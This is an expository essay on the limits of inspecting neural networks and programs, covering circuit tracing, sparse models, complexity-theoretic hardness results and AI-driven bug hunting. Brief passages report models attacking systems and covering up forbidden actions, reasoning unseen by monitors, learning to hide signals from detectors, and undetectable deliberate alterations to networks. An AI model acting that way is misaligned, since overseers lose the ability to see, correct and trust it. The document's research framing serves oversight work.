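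An inspector usually wants to know what a model will do on prompts nobody has tried, so a map that covers all prompts would be much more useful. Ameisen and colleagues tried to build one from the weights between features. But millions of features share the same channels, so almost all of them are connected to some degree. Two features can have a large weight between them that never affects an answer, because they are never active together. In their example, many of the strongest connections to a feature for naming games had no clear link to games.

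Giving more importance to connections between features that are often active together made the list much more sensible. But this correction depends on the text used to measure activity. A connection that never matters in ordinary text could matter for an unusual prompt, and the corrected map would leave it out.

### Models built to have small circuits

Researchers at OpenAI tried training models that are easier to read, instead of looking for better ways to read ordinary ones. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues described language models trained with nearly all their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has just a few connections, which a person can follow.

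In one example, the sparse model has to close a quotation in Python code, where the closing mark must match the opening one, whether single or double. One neuron detects quotation marks of either kind, and another distinguishes single from double. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit is about as easy to follow as a short function in a program.

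According to *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, such circuits need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours roughly as complex as the one in GPT-2 small, and people can often understand them fully with a day's work. Comparing six parts with 1,600 probably overstates the improvement, since the tasks and models differ. Gao and colleagues found that circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. That is still a big difference, and it shows that the training method affects how hard a network is to inspect.

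A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model with the same abilities. A company is unlikely to accept that much extra computation for a leading model. Larger sparse models offer a better balance between ability and readability, but the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The essay suggests using sparse models to learn what circuits look like, or linking one to an ordinary model to explain a small part of the ordinary model's behaviour.

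The readable circuits are also a selected sample. According to the essay, a neuron picked at random from a sparse model is much harder to interpret than one in the circuits the researchers isolated.

### What CircuitLasso costs

Tracing a network's computation involves finding the connections and understanding them. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues at Lehigh University and IBM, 2026) addresses the first task. Its method, CircuitLasso, needs no experiments on individual connections. It runs the model on many examples, records the activations, and uses a statistical technique, the lasso, to predict each part's activation from those of earlier parts. The lasso penalises non-zero weights, so most connections get a weight of exactly zero. The remaining connections form the proposed circuit.

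For a model's own neurons, the cost grows in proportion to:

M × L(L − 1) × d² / (2√ε)

Here M is the number of examples, L is the number of places in the model where the researchers record activations, and d is the number of neurons at each place. ε is how far the result may fall short of the best possible fit. If a model grows from 12 such places to 24 and doubles in width, the computation required rises nearly 17-fold, while the number of weights in a typical transformer rises only eightfold. So even with this faster method, finding all the connections takes more computation per weight as models get bigger.

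For the features of a sparse autoencoder, the formula for each pair of places is:

M × D² / √ε

D, the number of features at each place, is much larger than d. If there are 32 times as many features as neurons, tracing takes 1,024 times as much work. With a million features at each of two places, there are a trillion possible connections between them, as many as the weights in the model at the start of this section.

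The published timings look much better than these formulas suggest. In one test, Yin and colleagues used models trained to guess people's professions from short biographies. Profession was correlated with gender in the training data, so the models partly relied on gender. The researchers looked for the features responsible and removed them, comparing CircuitLasso with SHIFT, an older method that uses experiments.

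| Model | Weights | SHIFT | CircuitLasso | Features CircuitLasso selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 258 seconds | 37 seconds | 41 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 371 seconds | 47 seconds | 55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 908 seconds | 107 seconds | 59 |

The largest model has nearly 130 times as many weights as the smallest, but CircuitLasso took only about three times as long. However, this test linked features from a single layer directly to the answer, so the computation required grows with D, not D². The times also exclude the work of a person who had to read features and decide which ones were about gender. The test shows that the time needed to answer a narrow question can grow much more slowly than the model, but tracing a computation through many layers is a different task, which Yin and colleagues did only for GPT-2 small.

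On 17 small test cases, most of them artificial networks with known circuits, CircuitLasso was three times as fast as the best experimental method and about as accurate. It averaged 3.2 errors per circuit, compared with 3.0 for the experimental method, and most of its errors were missing connections. The main risk is that it links features because they vary together, even if one doesn't cause the other. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for hunger and thirst to one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suspect that the two ideas appear together in many sentences.

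### Short explanations and faithful ones

A complete list of a network's weights is a perfectly faithful explanation of its computation, but nobody can understand it. "The model worked out that Dallas is in Texas" is easy to understand but leaves out nearly everything. Every method for tracing a computation has to fall somewhere between these extremes. Researchers choose the balance when they set a sparse autoencoder's sparsity coefficient, α, and again when they decide how much of an attribution graph to remove.

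Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of features and other nodes in a graph to a tenth while losing only 20 per cent of the behaviour it explains. That is enough for someone who wants to know roughly how a model finds the capital of Texas, but the missing 20 per cent may be the part that matters to someone who has to rule out a dangerous exception. An engineer who reads only the most important tenth of a program has the same problem, but the rest of the program is written in the same language, whereas the error terms in a graph have no readable contents.

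Researchers can measure how faithful a circuit is by replacing all activations outside it with averages. If the circuit explains the behaviour, the model should behave as before. The result depends on which averages they use. In the GPT-2 study, the averages came from sentences of the same type, so they could still carry information those sentences share, such as the presence of two names. For the sparse models, Gao and colleagues took averages over ordinary training text, which is a harder test.

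Causal scrubbing is a harder test, in which researchers swap activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right and check whether the model performs as well as before. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest measures its author's team could devise, so researchers use weaker ones. It adds that researchers have little incentive to adopt stricter tests, because nobody wants to publish a circuit that seems only as impressive as earlier ones.

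### Two circuits for one behaviour

Even a short circuit that passes a test may not be the only one that does. The exclusive-or network can show how this happens. It has two neurons in the middle, h₁ and h₂. Suppose we add two more that compute the same function in another way:

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = ½(h₁ − 2h₂) + ½(h₃ + h₄)

We count any output above 0.25 as a yes. A researcher can now switch off either pair and see what the other does alone.

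| Input (x₁, x₂) | All four neurons | Only h₁ and h₂ | Only h₃ and h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When the inputs are bits, either pair of neurons gives the right answer without the other. One researcher could report that the network counts the ones and corrects the result when both inputs are one, and another that it measures the difference between the inputs. Both circuits have two neurons and pass the same test. But the test doesn't include the input 0.5 and 0.5, where only the first circuit matches the full network's output. An inspector who had chosen the second circuit would predict that output incorrectly.

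In early 2025 Maxime Méloux and three co-authors found the same problem in networks they had trained. They used small networks that compute logic functions, so they could list every candidate explanation instead of stopping at the first good one. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. Several algorithms matched, and the same algorithm could match different parts of the network.

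Nobody can list every candidate in a large model, so we don't know how often this happens there. The backup heads in GPT-2 small suggest that duplicate routes also occur outside toy examples. A network may really use more than one circuit, as the four-neuron network does, so finding several isn't always a failure. The danger is that a researcher finds one that works and stops looking.

A method may also find a convincing explanation where there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. It involved so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance, and it did not correct for this.

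Méloux and colleagues argue that research on neural networks has the same weakness. They cite evidence that several common methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. Running the same method on an untrained network is a simple check that would catch some of the worst mistakes, though it would not have ruled out either circuit in the four-neuron example. All of this adds work, because a careful researcher has to look for rival explanations after finding the first.

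### Whether to keep trying for a full explanation

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how these interact. Over the past year the team has turned towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models think at different levels of abstraction, which need not involve tracing every part.

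Several of Lindsey's reasons concern urgent problems with current models. AI companies often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so its team wants to monitor activations directly. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. To find out why, investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, which is a much narrower question than how the whole model works.

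Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In December 2025 Nanda, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring their progress. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recommends proxy tasks, tests on today's models that stand in for problems people expect later. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* is harsher, arguing that more than a decade of research gives reason to doubt that detailed explanations will ever provide the control people hope for.

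*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* appeared shortly after DeepMind's announcement and defends the full programme. Its author compares narrower methods to fixing broken software by switching settings until it works. Such a fix may hold for a while, but nobody knows when it will fail. People who understand why a safety method works are more likely to notice that a new model will break it. The author also thinks that progress is measurable, and cites the reduction in circuit size since 2022 as evidence.

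One reader added in the comments that a model trained to avoid setting off a narrow detector may learn to hide the signal instead of changing its behaviour. A deeper understanding could help the company correct the cause. Hidden signals are a serious problem for detectors that companies use in training, but much less so for investigations after an incident, which are a large part of what Lindsey describes.

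Another commenter doubted that the full programme has an achievable goal, because no person could hold all the details of a large model in their head. A reader who looked up just the details relevant to one question could not be certain of the answer without showing that nothing elsewhere in the model could overturn it, and that requires knowing the whole model. Inspectors would face the same difficulty if they had to prove that a car contains no defeat device. The commenter thought that even a less than certain answer would be hard to get, partly because some parts take over when researchers switch others off, as in GPT-2 small.

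This objection is strong against perfect understanding, but the essay's author does not promise that and says it may be impossible. A partial explanation could still be better than none if researchers know roughly how much it leaves out. The commenter also wants some of this research to continue, because it may apply to future systems very different from current ones.

Much of the disagreement is about time. Lindsey's team wants results within 18 months. Tracing takes a few hours for each word of output, so nobody will trace a leading model in that time without much faster methods or AI systems to do most of the work. The essay's author has a longer plan, in which researchers fully understand a small model and then apply what they learn to the next one. The first target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, which OpenAI released in 2018.

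## Mathematical limits on inspecting programs and networks

Faster tools could cut the hours that tracing takes, but other limits would remain because they apply to any reader, human or machine. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can answer certain questions about every program. They have also shown that any procedure that answers similar questions about every neural network is probably very slow on some networks.

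### Why no procedure can judge every program

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do, such as returning 0 for every input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as having more than 100 lines.

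The proof builds on Turing's result about stopping. Suppose somebody had written a function, halts(p, x), that always tells whether program p eventually stops on input x. Then anybody could write this:

```
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p): loop forever
    else: stop
```

When contrary runs on its own text, it runs forever if halts returns "it stops" and stops if halts returns "it runs forever". Either way halts is wrong, so no such function can exist.

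An inspector might settle for a narrower question, such as whether a program ever opens a valve while a pump is running. Suppose a function called safe always answered this correctly. To find out whether some program p stops on input x, one could write the following and pass it to safe:

```
def test():
    simulate p on input x    # the simulation can't reach the valve
    start the pump and open the valve
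```

The last line runs only if the simulation finishes, so `test` is unsafe exactly when `p` stops on `x`. A perfect `safe` could therefore tell whether any program stops on a given input, which `halts` cannot do. The same argument, with another behaviour in the last line, rules out a perfect checker for that behaviour too.

Rice's theorem still allows a checker that sometimes gives no answer, or one that can reject correct programs, as compilers do when they can't confirm a program's types. People can also prove properties of a particular program, as the seL4 team did.

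The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with m bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ᵐ states, so if it hasn't stopped after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. With 1,000 bits, that could take about 10³⁰¹ steps. Such questions can therefore always be answered in principle for real computers and for networks, but the computation may take far too long to carry out.

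### Checking a network case by case

To produce one output, a network of fixed size does a fixed number of calculations and then stops, so Rice's theorem does not apply to it. (It does apply to AI agents that can write and run programs of any kind, if nothing limits their time and memory.)

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the standard question in network verification as whether any input in a specified range leads to an output in a specified unsafe set. For a ReLU network, an algorithm can always answer this question exactly if linear constraints define both the range and the unsafe set.

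A verifier can determine whether a ReLU network can ever give an unsafe output because each ReLU unit has only two states, on (active) and off (zero). Once we fix which units are on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula, and the verifier can use linear programming to check quickly whether that formula can give an unsafe output. The verifier repeats this check for every pattern of active units, and a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ patterns.

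The exclusive-or network from earlier has three ReLU units and so up to eight patterns, but only two matter for inputs between 0 and 1. As the sum of the inputs increases, the output rises in one pattern and falls in the other. The output never exceeds 1 in either pattern, so two short checks are enough to prove this limit for infinitely many inputs.

The number of patterns that can occur also depends on the number of inputs. With two inputs, each unit in the first layer switches between off and on at a straight line, and 100 lines cut a plane into at most 5,051 pieces. With 100 inputs, all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns may occur.

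### Why a faster method is unlikely

Verification is NP-complete, which is good reason to doubt that any method can verify every network quickly, even a cleverer one that avoids going through the patterns one by one.

A problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for any of them would give one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

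Deciding whether a network has an unsafe input is in NP, because anyone who knows the right on/off pattern can confirm that such an input exists by solving one linear program. The problem is also among the hardest in NP, which we can show by turning 3-SAT, a known NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true.

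Give the network one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable, and write "not x" as 1 − x. For a clause with the terms p, q and r, compute:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

This is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all three are false. Fractions could cheat, since setting every input to 0.5 makes every clause equal 1. So for each input the network also computes a penalty:

penalty = x − ReLU(2x − 1)

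The penalty is zero when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. The network's output is the sum of the clauses minus the sum of the penalties. With m clauses, the output can reach m only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the output can reach m would solve 3-SAT quickly, and so every other problem in NP.

The network in this argument has a single layer of ReLU units, so the difficulty remains even in shallow networks. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the hardness result to a 2017 paper by Guy Katz and colleagues and a later one by Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange.

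Programs have the same problem even without loops. A programmer can write the same formula as "if" statements that lead to a line opening the valve, and deciding whether any run can reach that line means solving 3-SAT.

Verifiers do better than the worst case suggests, partly because many units can't change state within the range that matters. In the exclusive-or network, h₁ is never off for inputs between 0 and 1, so the verifier has only one case to check for it. For the other units, a verifier can replace exact values with upper and lower bounds, which is much faster but sometimes gives no answer. According to Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, the networks these tools can handle have grown rapidly in size in recent years.

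### Which questions about circuits are hard

Verification concerns a network's outputs, but researchers who trace its computations ask about its parts. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows how hard many of those questions are to answer for multi-layer perceptrons, the plain layered networks that also make up a large part of every transformer. In the table, "fast" means polynomial time.

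| Question | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Do some u neurons or fewer give the network's output on their own? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Would removing some u neurons or fewer change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k neurons or fewer overlap with every circuit that gives the output? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| How many circuits of limited size give the output? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
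| Does the output survive the loss of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Fast | Open |
| Which circuit gives the output and has at least one neuron it can't lose? | Fast | Open |

A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The class coNP contains yes-or-no questions where a "no" is easy to check, and #P contains problems of counting solutions.

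The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems in the first row are probably even harder. A researcher can check a circuit on one input by running it, but to check it on all possible inputs, they have to solve a verification problem for each circuit they consider. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some published circuits match a network on the test examples but fail on other inputs.

Finding a small sufficient circuit stays hard when the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights, and even when the circuit itself is tiny. Unless widely held assumptions are false, there is also no fast method guaranteed to find a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within any percentage a researcher chooses.

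Checking whether the output stays the same whichever neurons are removed is easier when the removals are restricted to a small group. The number of combinations to test depends only on the size of the group, so for 20 neurons a researcher could try all 2²⁰, about a million.

The question in the last row is easy because the answer has to meet a much weaker condition. One can put the neurons in any order and remove more and more of them from the front. The output is right with none removed and wrong with all removed, so at some point removing one more neuron makes it wrong. A binary search finds such a removal in about 20 tests for a network of a million neurons. The neurons left just before that removal form a quasi-minimal circuit, in which one neuron is certainly necessary but thousands of others may not be.

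Adolfi and colleagues think popular methods find circuits of roughly this kind. One such method, introduced by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, removes parts of a network one at a time and leaves each part out if the network's behaviour barely worsens. The method runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to find the smallest circuit in every case. Researchers who call a circuit minimal should therefore say in what sense.

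### Circuits with guarantees

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses of "minimal". One of their examples is a toy network with two input bits, a and b, and six parts. The parts output b, a, a, a⊕b, a⊕b and 0, where ⊕ means exclusive-or, and the network combines all six outputs with exclusive-or. Everything cancels except b. The following circuits also compute b:

| Guarantee | A circuit that meets it |
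|---|---|
| Removing some one part breaks it | All six parts |
| Removing any one part breaks it | b, a, a |
| Removing any group of parts breaks it | a, a⊕b |
| No working circuit has fewer parts | b |

The second circuit shows why testing parts one at a time isn't enough. Removing either copy of a breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves b, which works by itself. The guarantee in the second row may require a number of tests that grows with the square of the number of parts. For a million parts, that could mean a trillion tests, compared with about 20 for the first row.

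Hadad and colleagues also replace tests on sample inputs with proofs. They attach a copy of the circuit to the full network, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to determine whether their outputs can differ by more than a set amount. The answer holds for every input in a continuous range, such as all images within a small distance of a given photograph. In their experiments on vision models, tiny changes to the input made circuits found by sampling produce different outputs from the full network.

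For the four-neuron exclusive-or network from the previous section, such a proof over all inputs between 0 and 1 would have ruled out the pair h₃ and h₄, and also the pair h₁ and h₂, which gives the wrong answer for the inputs 0.3 and 0.

The guarantees are computationally hard to obtain, since every proof requires solving an NP-hard verification problem. The experiments used standard vision models from verification research, which are tiny compared with leading language models. Each proof also covers only images close to one photograph, which leaves out most of the images a model might be given.

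Another weakness is that the circuit researchers find can depend on which examples they chose to define the behaviour. In earlier work cited by *Certified Circuits* (2026), paraphrasing the prompts was enough to change the circuits markedly. *Certified Circuits* provides guarantees about whether the same circuit turns up when the examples change.

### Proving that something is unnecessary

Finding a small circuit means showing that the rest of the network doesn't matter. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studies a similar task for systems in general, which is to prove that removing an input, such as a sensor, would not change any decision. This is obvious from the code if the system never reads the input, but if it does, checking even a single removal is coNP-complete.

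A small program shows why. Let F be any formula over some bits, and let z be one more bit:

```
if z and F(bits): sound the alarm
```

The program can do without z only if F is false for every setting of the bits. A single setting that makes F true is enough to show that z matters, but showing that it doesn't requires ruling out every setting. That may be why old code piles up in large systems. A programmer can add a special case in minutes, but proving that it is no longer needed can take far more work.

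Simas also measured how far the results of tests and proofs can differ. He used a handwritten-digit classifier that reads each image as 16 blocks, each with four possible values. On 510 held-out images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce every prediction, but 15 were needed for all 4¹⁶ (about 4.3 billion) possible images. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two images that get different predictions even though they differ only in parts a smaller set would ignore.

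Many of the 4.3 billion images would not resemble anything a person has written, so a user might reasonably be satisfied with 11 blocks, but an inspector worried about strange inputs would not. The full check was feasible because the classifier is a decision tree, which divides the possible images into boxes and gives one prediction for each, so Simas could compare boxes instead of images. If a classifier had no such structure built in, an inspector would have to find one before attempting a full check.

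Even additive models, which many people consider easy to interpret, can be hard to check. An additive model computes a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that for most of these models, it is coNP-complete to determine whether a given input ever matters. When the model classifies by comparing the total with a threshold, the input matters only if some combination of the others brings the total close enough to the threshold for it to change the classification, and there may be exponentially many combinations to consider.

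Other questions do become easier when a network is additive, meaning that it sums a separate contribution from each input. One is finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a particular prediction. For an ordinary network, this can require solving exponentially many verification problems. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues show that for an additive network, one can rank the inputs by how much each could lower the total, then find the smallest set with a binary search. The separate contributions help in the same way as modules in a program.

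### How understanding shortens a proof

Knowing how a network works can also replace some of the searching. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea by proving how accurate small networks are, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 one-layer transformers to pick the largest number in a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right for 99.92 per cent of the possible lists.

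The simplest way to prove that figure is to run a model on all 64⁴ lists, about 17 million. This requires no understanding of how the model works, but it is possible only because the task is so small. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations a computer needs to carry it out.

They then found that the models' attention mechanism gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by 1. The largest number in the list therefore gets the most weight, and the model copies it to the output. The order of the list has little effect.

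This knowledge lets a proof skip most of the lists and check only certain simpler ones, with at most three different numbers. In these models, if the answer is right for those simpler lists, it must also be right for the more varied lists related to them. Shorter proofs avoid considering three numbers at once by using the fact that the weight on a number depends almost entirely on its size.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
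|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists of up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Consider only two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. By the paper's formulas, going from four numbers to eight would multiply the work of the first proof by about 34 million and that of the second by only four.

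The third proof is another 16 times shorter, but it guarantees only 70 per cent accuracy for models that are almost always right. A proof must allow for the worst case of whatever it leaves out. The models contain small, noise-like leftovers that mostly cancel in practice. If 10,000 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically about 100, but a proof that doesn't use the signs must allow for 10,000. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a model separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless.

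They suspect that such errors often cancel for reasons that have no short explanation. This would be a serious obstacle for deeper networks, where errors pass through many layers. One option they mention is to give up strict proof and estimate what the errors typically do.

Even so, the method is a useful test of an explanation. Researchers who say they understand a network should be able to use that understanding to prove something about it with less computation than trying every input. The proof of seL4 also depended on understanding, in the form of invariants, but seL4's verifiers could work from a design written by people. Gross and colleagues had to discover the design first, even though their network does only one trivial task.

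### What the 2026 refutation changed

The hardness results so far imply that a fast method is unlikely, but they don't show how slow the best method must be. To estimate that, researchers have often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It states that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

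In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Leaving aside a smaller factor, the new algorithm's running time is:

2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The exponent still grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and both companies' results come with computer-checked proofs. SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis that concerns formulas with longer clauses, is also false.

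Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time, so P may still differ from NP, and results that assume only P ≠ NP are unaffected.

| Result | What it assumes | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Nothing | Unchanged |
| No fast method for verification, small circuits or unnecessary inputs | P ≠ NP | Unchanged |
| Circuits for all inputs are strictly harder than circuits for one | NP ≠ Σ₂ᵖ | Unchanged |
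| Small circuits stay hard in shallow networks | FPT ≠ W[1] | One argument for the assumption is gone |
| Specific exponential running times | ETH or SETH | No longer supported |

In the fourth row, Adolfi and colleagues' proof that limiting the number of layers doesn't help assumes that FPT and W[1], two classes of problems, are different. Roughly, this means that finding k people who all know one another in a crowd of n takes time proportional to a power of n, and that the power keeps growing with k. ETH implies this assumption, so the refutation of ETH removes a reason to believe the assumption but doesn't show that it is false. Fortnow makes the same point about the consequences of ETH in general.

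If ETH were true, the network built from a 3-SAT formula would show that verifying some networks takes time exponential in their number of units. The result in the last row invalidates that argument, but it does not show that a faster verifier exists, because the new algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because turning that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Turning a network's arithmetic into 3-SAT also adds many variables.

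The refutation makes no difference to anyone who runs a verifier today. If we take the constant hidden in the running-time formula to be 1, the exponent for 65,536 variables is still n, so there is no gain. It falls to half of n only at about 10⁷⁷ variables, not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the real threshold is even higher, because OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

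### Worst cases and ordinary ones

Hardness theorems describe the worst case, which people may rarely meet. 3-SAT is the standard example of a hard problem, yet engineers routinely solve large formulas that come from real hardware and software. Their solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which has no good worst-case guarantee. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that a new algorithm with a better guarantee will never beat this technique in practice.

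Trained networks might likewise be much easier to inspect than the networks in the proofs, which are designed to be hard. Adolfi and colleagues accept this but think the evidence so far is against it, since methods for finding circuits often disagree with one another or miss what matters. That evidence is weak, because the methods may be poor or the networks may have several equally good circuits. Adolfi and colleagues also show that one can translate the NP-complete questions into SAT problems and use existing solvers, though nobody knows how well this would work on a large model.

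These theorems do little to separate programs from networks. One can rewrite any program with a fixed running time as a network, and any network as a program, without making it enormously larger, so both have similarly hard worst cases. Programs without a time limit have harder worst cases, because Rice's theorem applies to them. If large networks are harder to inspect than large programs in practice, the reason must be the kinds of programs and networks that people produce. Programmers can avoid constructions that are hard to check, whereas networks are not ordinarily trained to avoid them.

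Worst cases matter most when somebody has a reason to create one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can find some deliberate alterations to some networks, even with full access to the weights. Inspectors can therefore reasonably hope for an ordinary case only if they trust the people who built the system.

A proof also needs an exact statement of what to prove. Gross and colleagues' method works for any measure of performance that someone can specify formally. "Returns the largest of four numbers" is easy to specify, and "never opens the valve while the pump is running" is nearly as easy, but nobody has written a formula for "never gives dangerous medical advice".

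## What changes when AI systems do the reading

Humphreys defines opacity relative to an agent, so a system that is opaque to one reader may not be opaque to a faster one. AI systems now read both large programs and neural networks. So far they have achieved much more with programs, probably because people have better ways to check their reports about programs than about networks.

### Defects that people had missed for decades

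In 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in widely used software. Many of the flaws it found were 10 or 20 years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the results, as of 22 May, of a scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six independent security firms did most of the checking.

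| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Real and rated high or critical by people too | 1,094 (62.4%) |

About one in ten of the checked findings was a false alarm, and another 28 per cent were real but the model had overestimated their severity. These rates might not hold for the 16,817 findings that the model rated as less severe.

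In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026) described a larger effort on a single program, the Linux kernel. AI agents search the code for flaws, and later stages confirm each flaw, assess how dangerous it is and write a patch. One run found 1,724 flaws, of which 948 would let an ordinary user take control of the machine. According to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026), human researchers reviewed the findings before sending them to the kernel's maintainers.

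The run cost $1.2 million, about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. At $60 an hour, the same money would pay for 20,000 hours of careful human reading, enough to cover 4 million lines, a tenth of the kernel. Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026) reports that the model, too, received only part of the kernel. But the run also produced patches, which a single human reading would not.

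An earlier OpenAI model working in the same system exploited only 166 flaws, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Because the surrounding software stayed the same, this is unusually direct evidence that the limit depends on the reader. Some of the gain may come from specialised training, because the newer model is a version of GPT-6 Astra tuned for security work and the older one was a general model.

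### How many defects are left

If a better reader finds more than five times as many serious flaws, the earlier count was a poor guide to the total, and so is the new one. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. In November, OpenAI's model found another 81 that Mozilla rated as high severity. Unless newer code introduced all 81, the first search missed some of them.

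Two searches can give a rough estimate of what remains. Ecologists count the fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and seeing how many fish in a second catch carry marks, and software engineers have borrowed the method for inspections. If two readers independently find 100 defects each, with 50 in common, the estimated total is:

100 × 100 / 50 = 200

Together the readers found 150 of them, so about 50 remain. The estimate is too low if both readers tend to miss the same difficult cases, as AI models trained on similar code may well do.

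Reading speed is no longer much of an obstacle. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a scan in which a small, cheap model reads each file separately, at about a minute per file. With 100 files processed at once, the scan takes ten minutes to read 1,000. If the files average 500 lines, a person reading 200 lines an hour would need 2,500 hours. However, a model given one file at a time can easily miss a fault that depends on several files, such as one that arises when distant parts of a program change the same global variable. The scan also looks only for memory errors in C and C++ programs.

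People still have to confirm and fix the flaws that AI systems find, and this now takes longer than finding them. By late May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes the same strain on the Linux kernel's maintainers in September.

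A maintainer can check a model's bug report without trusting the model, because the report can include a test that triggers the bug. Anyone can run that test before and after the patch. AI systems can also help people build such tests faster. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits used a model to set up a laboratory for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. The setup took less than a day, and they estimated that it would have taken at least several weeks by hand.

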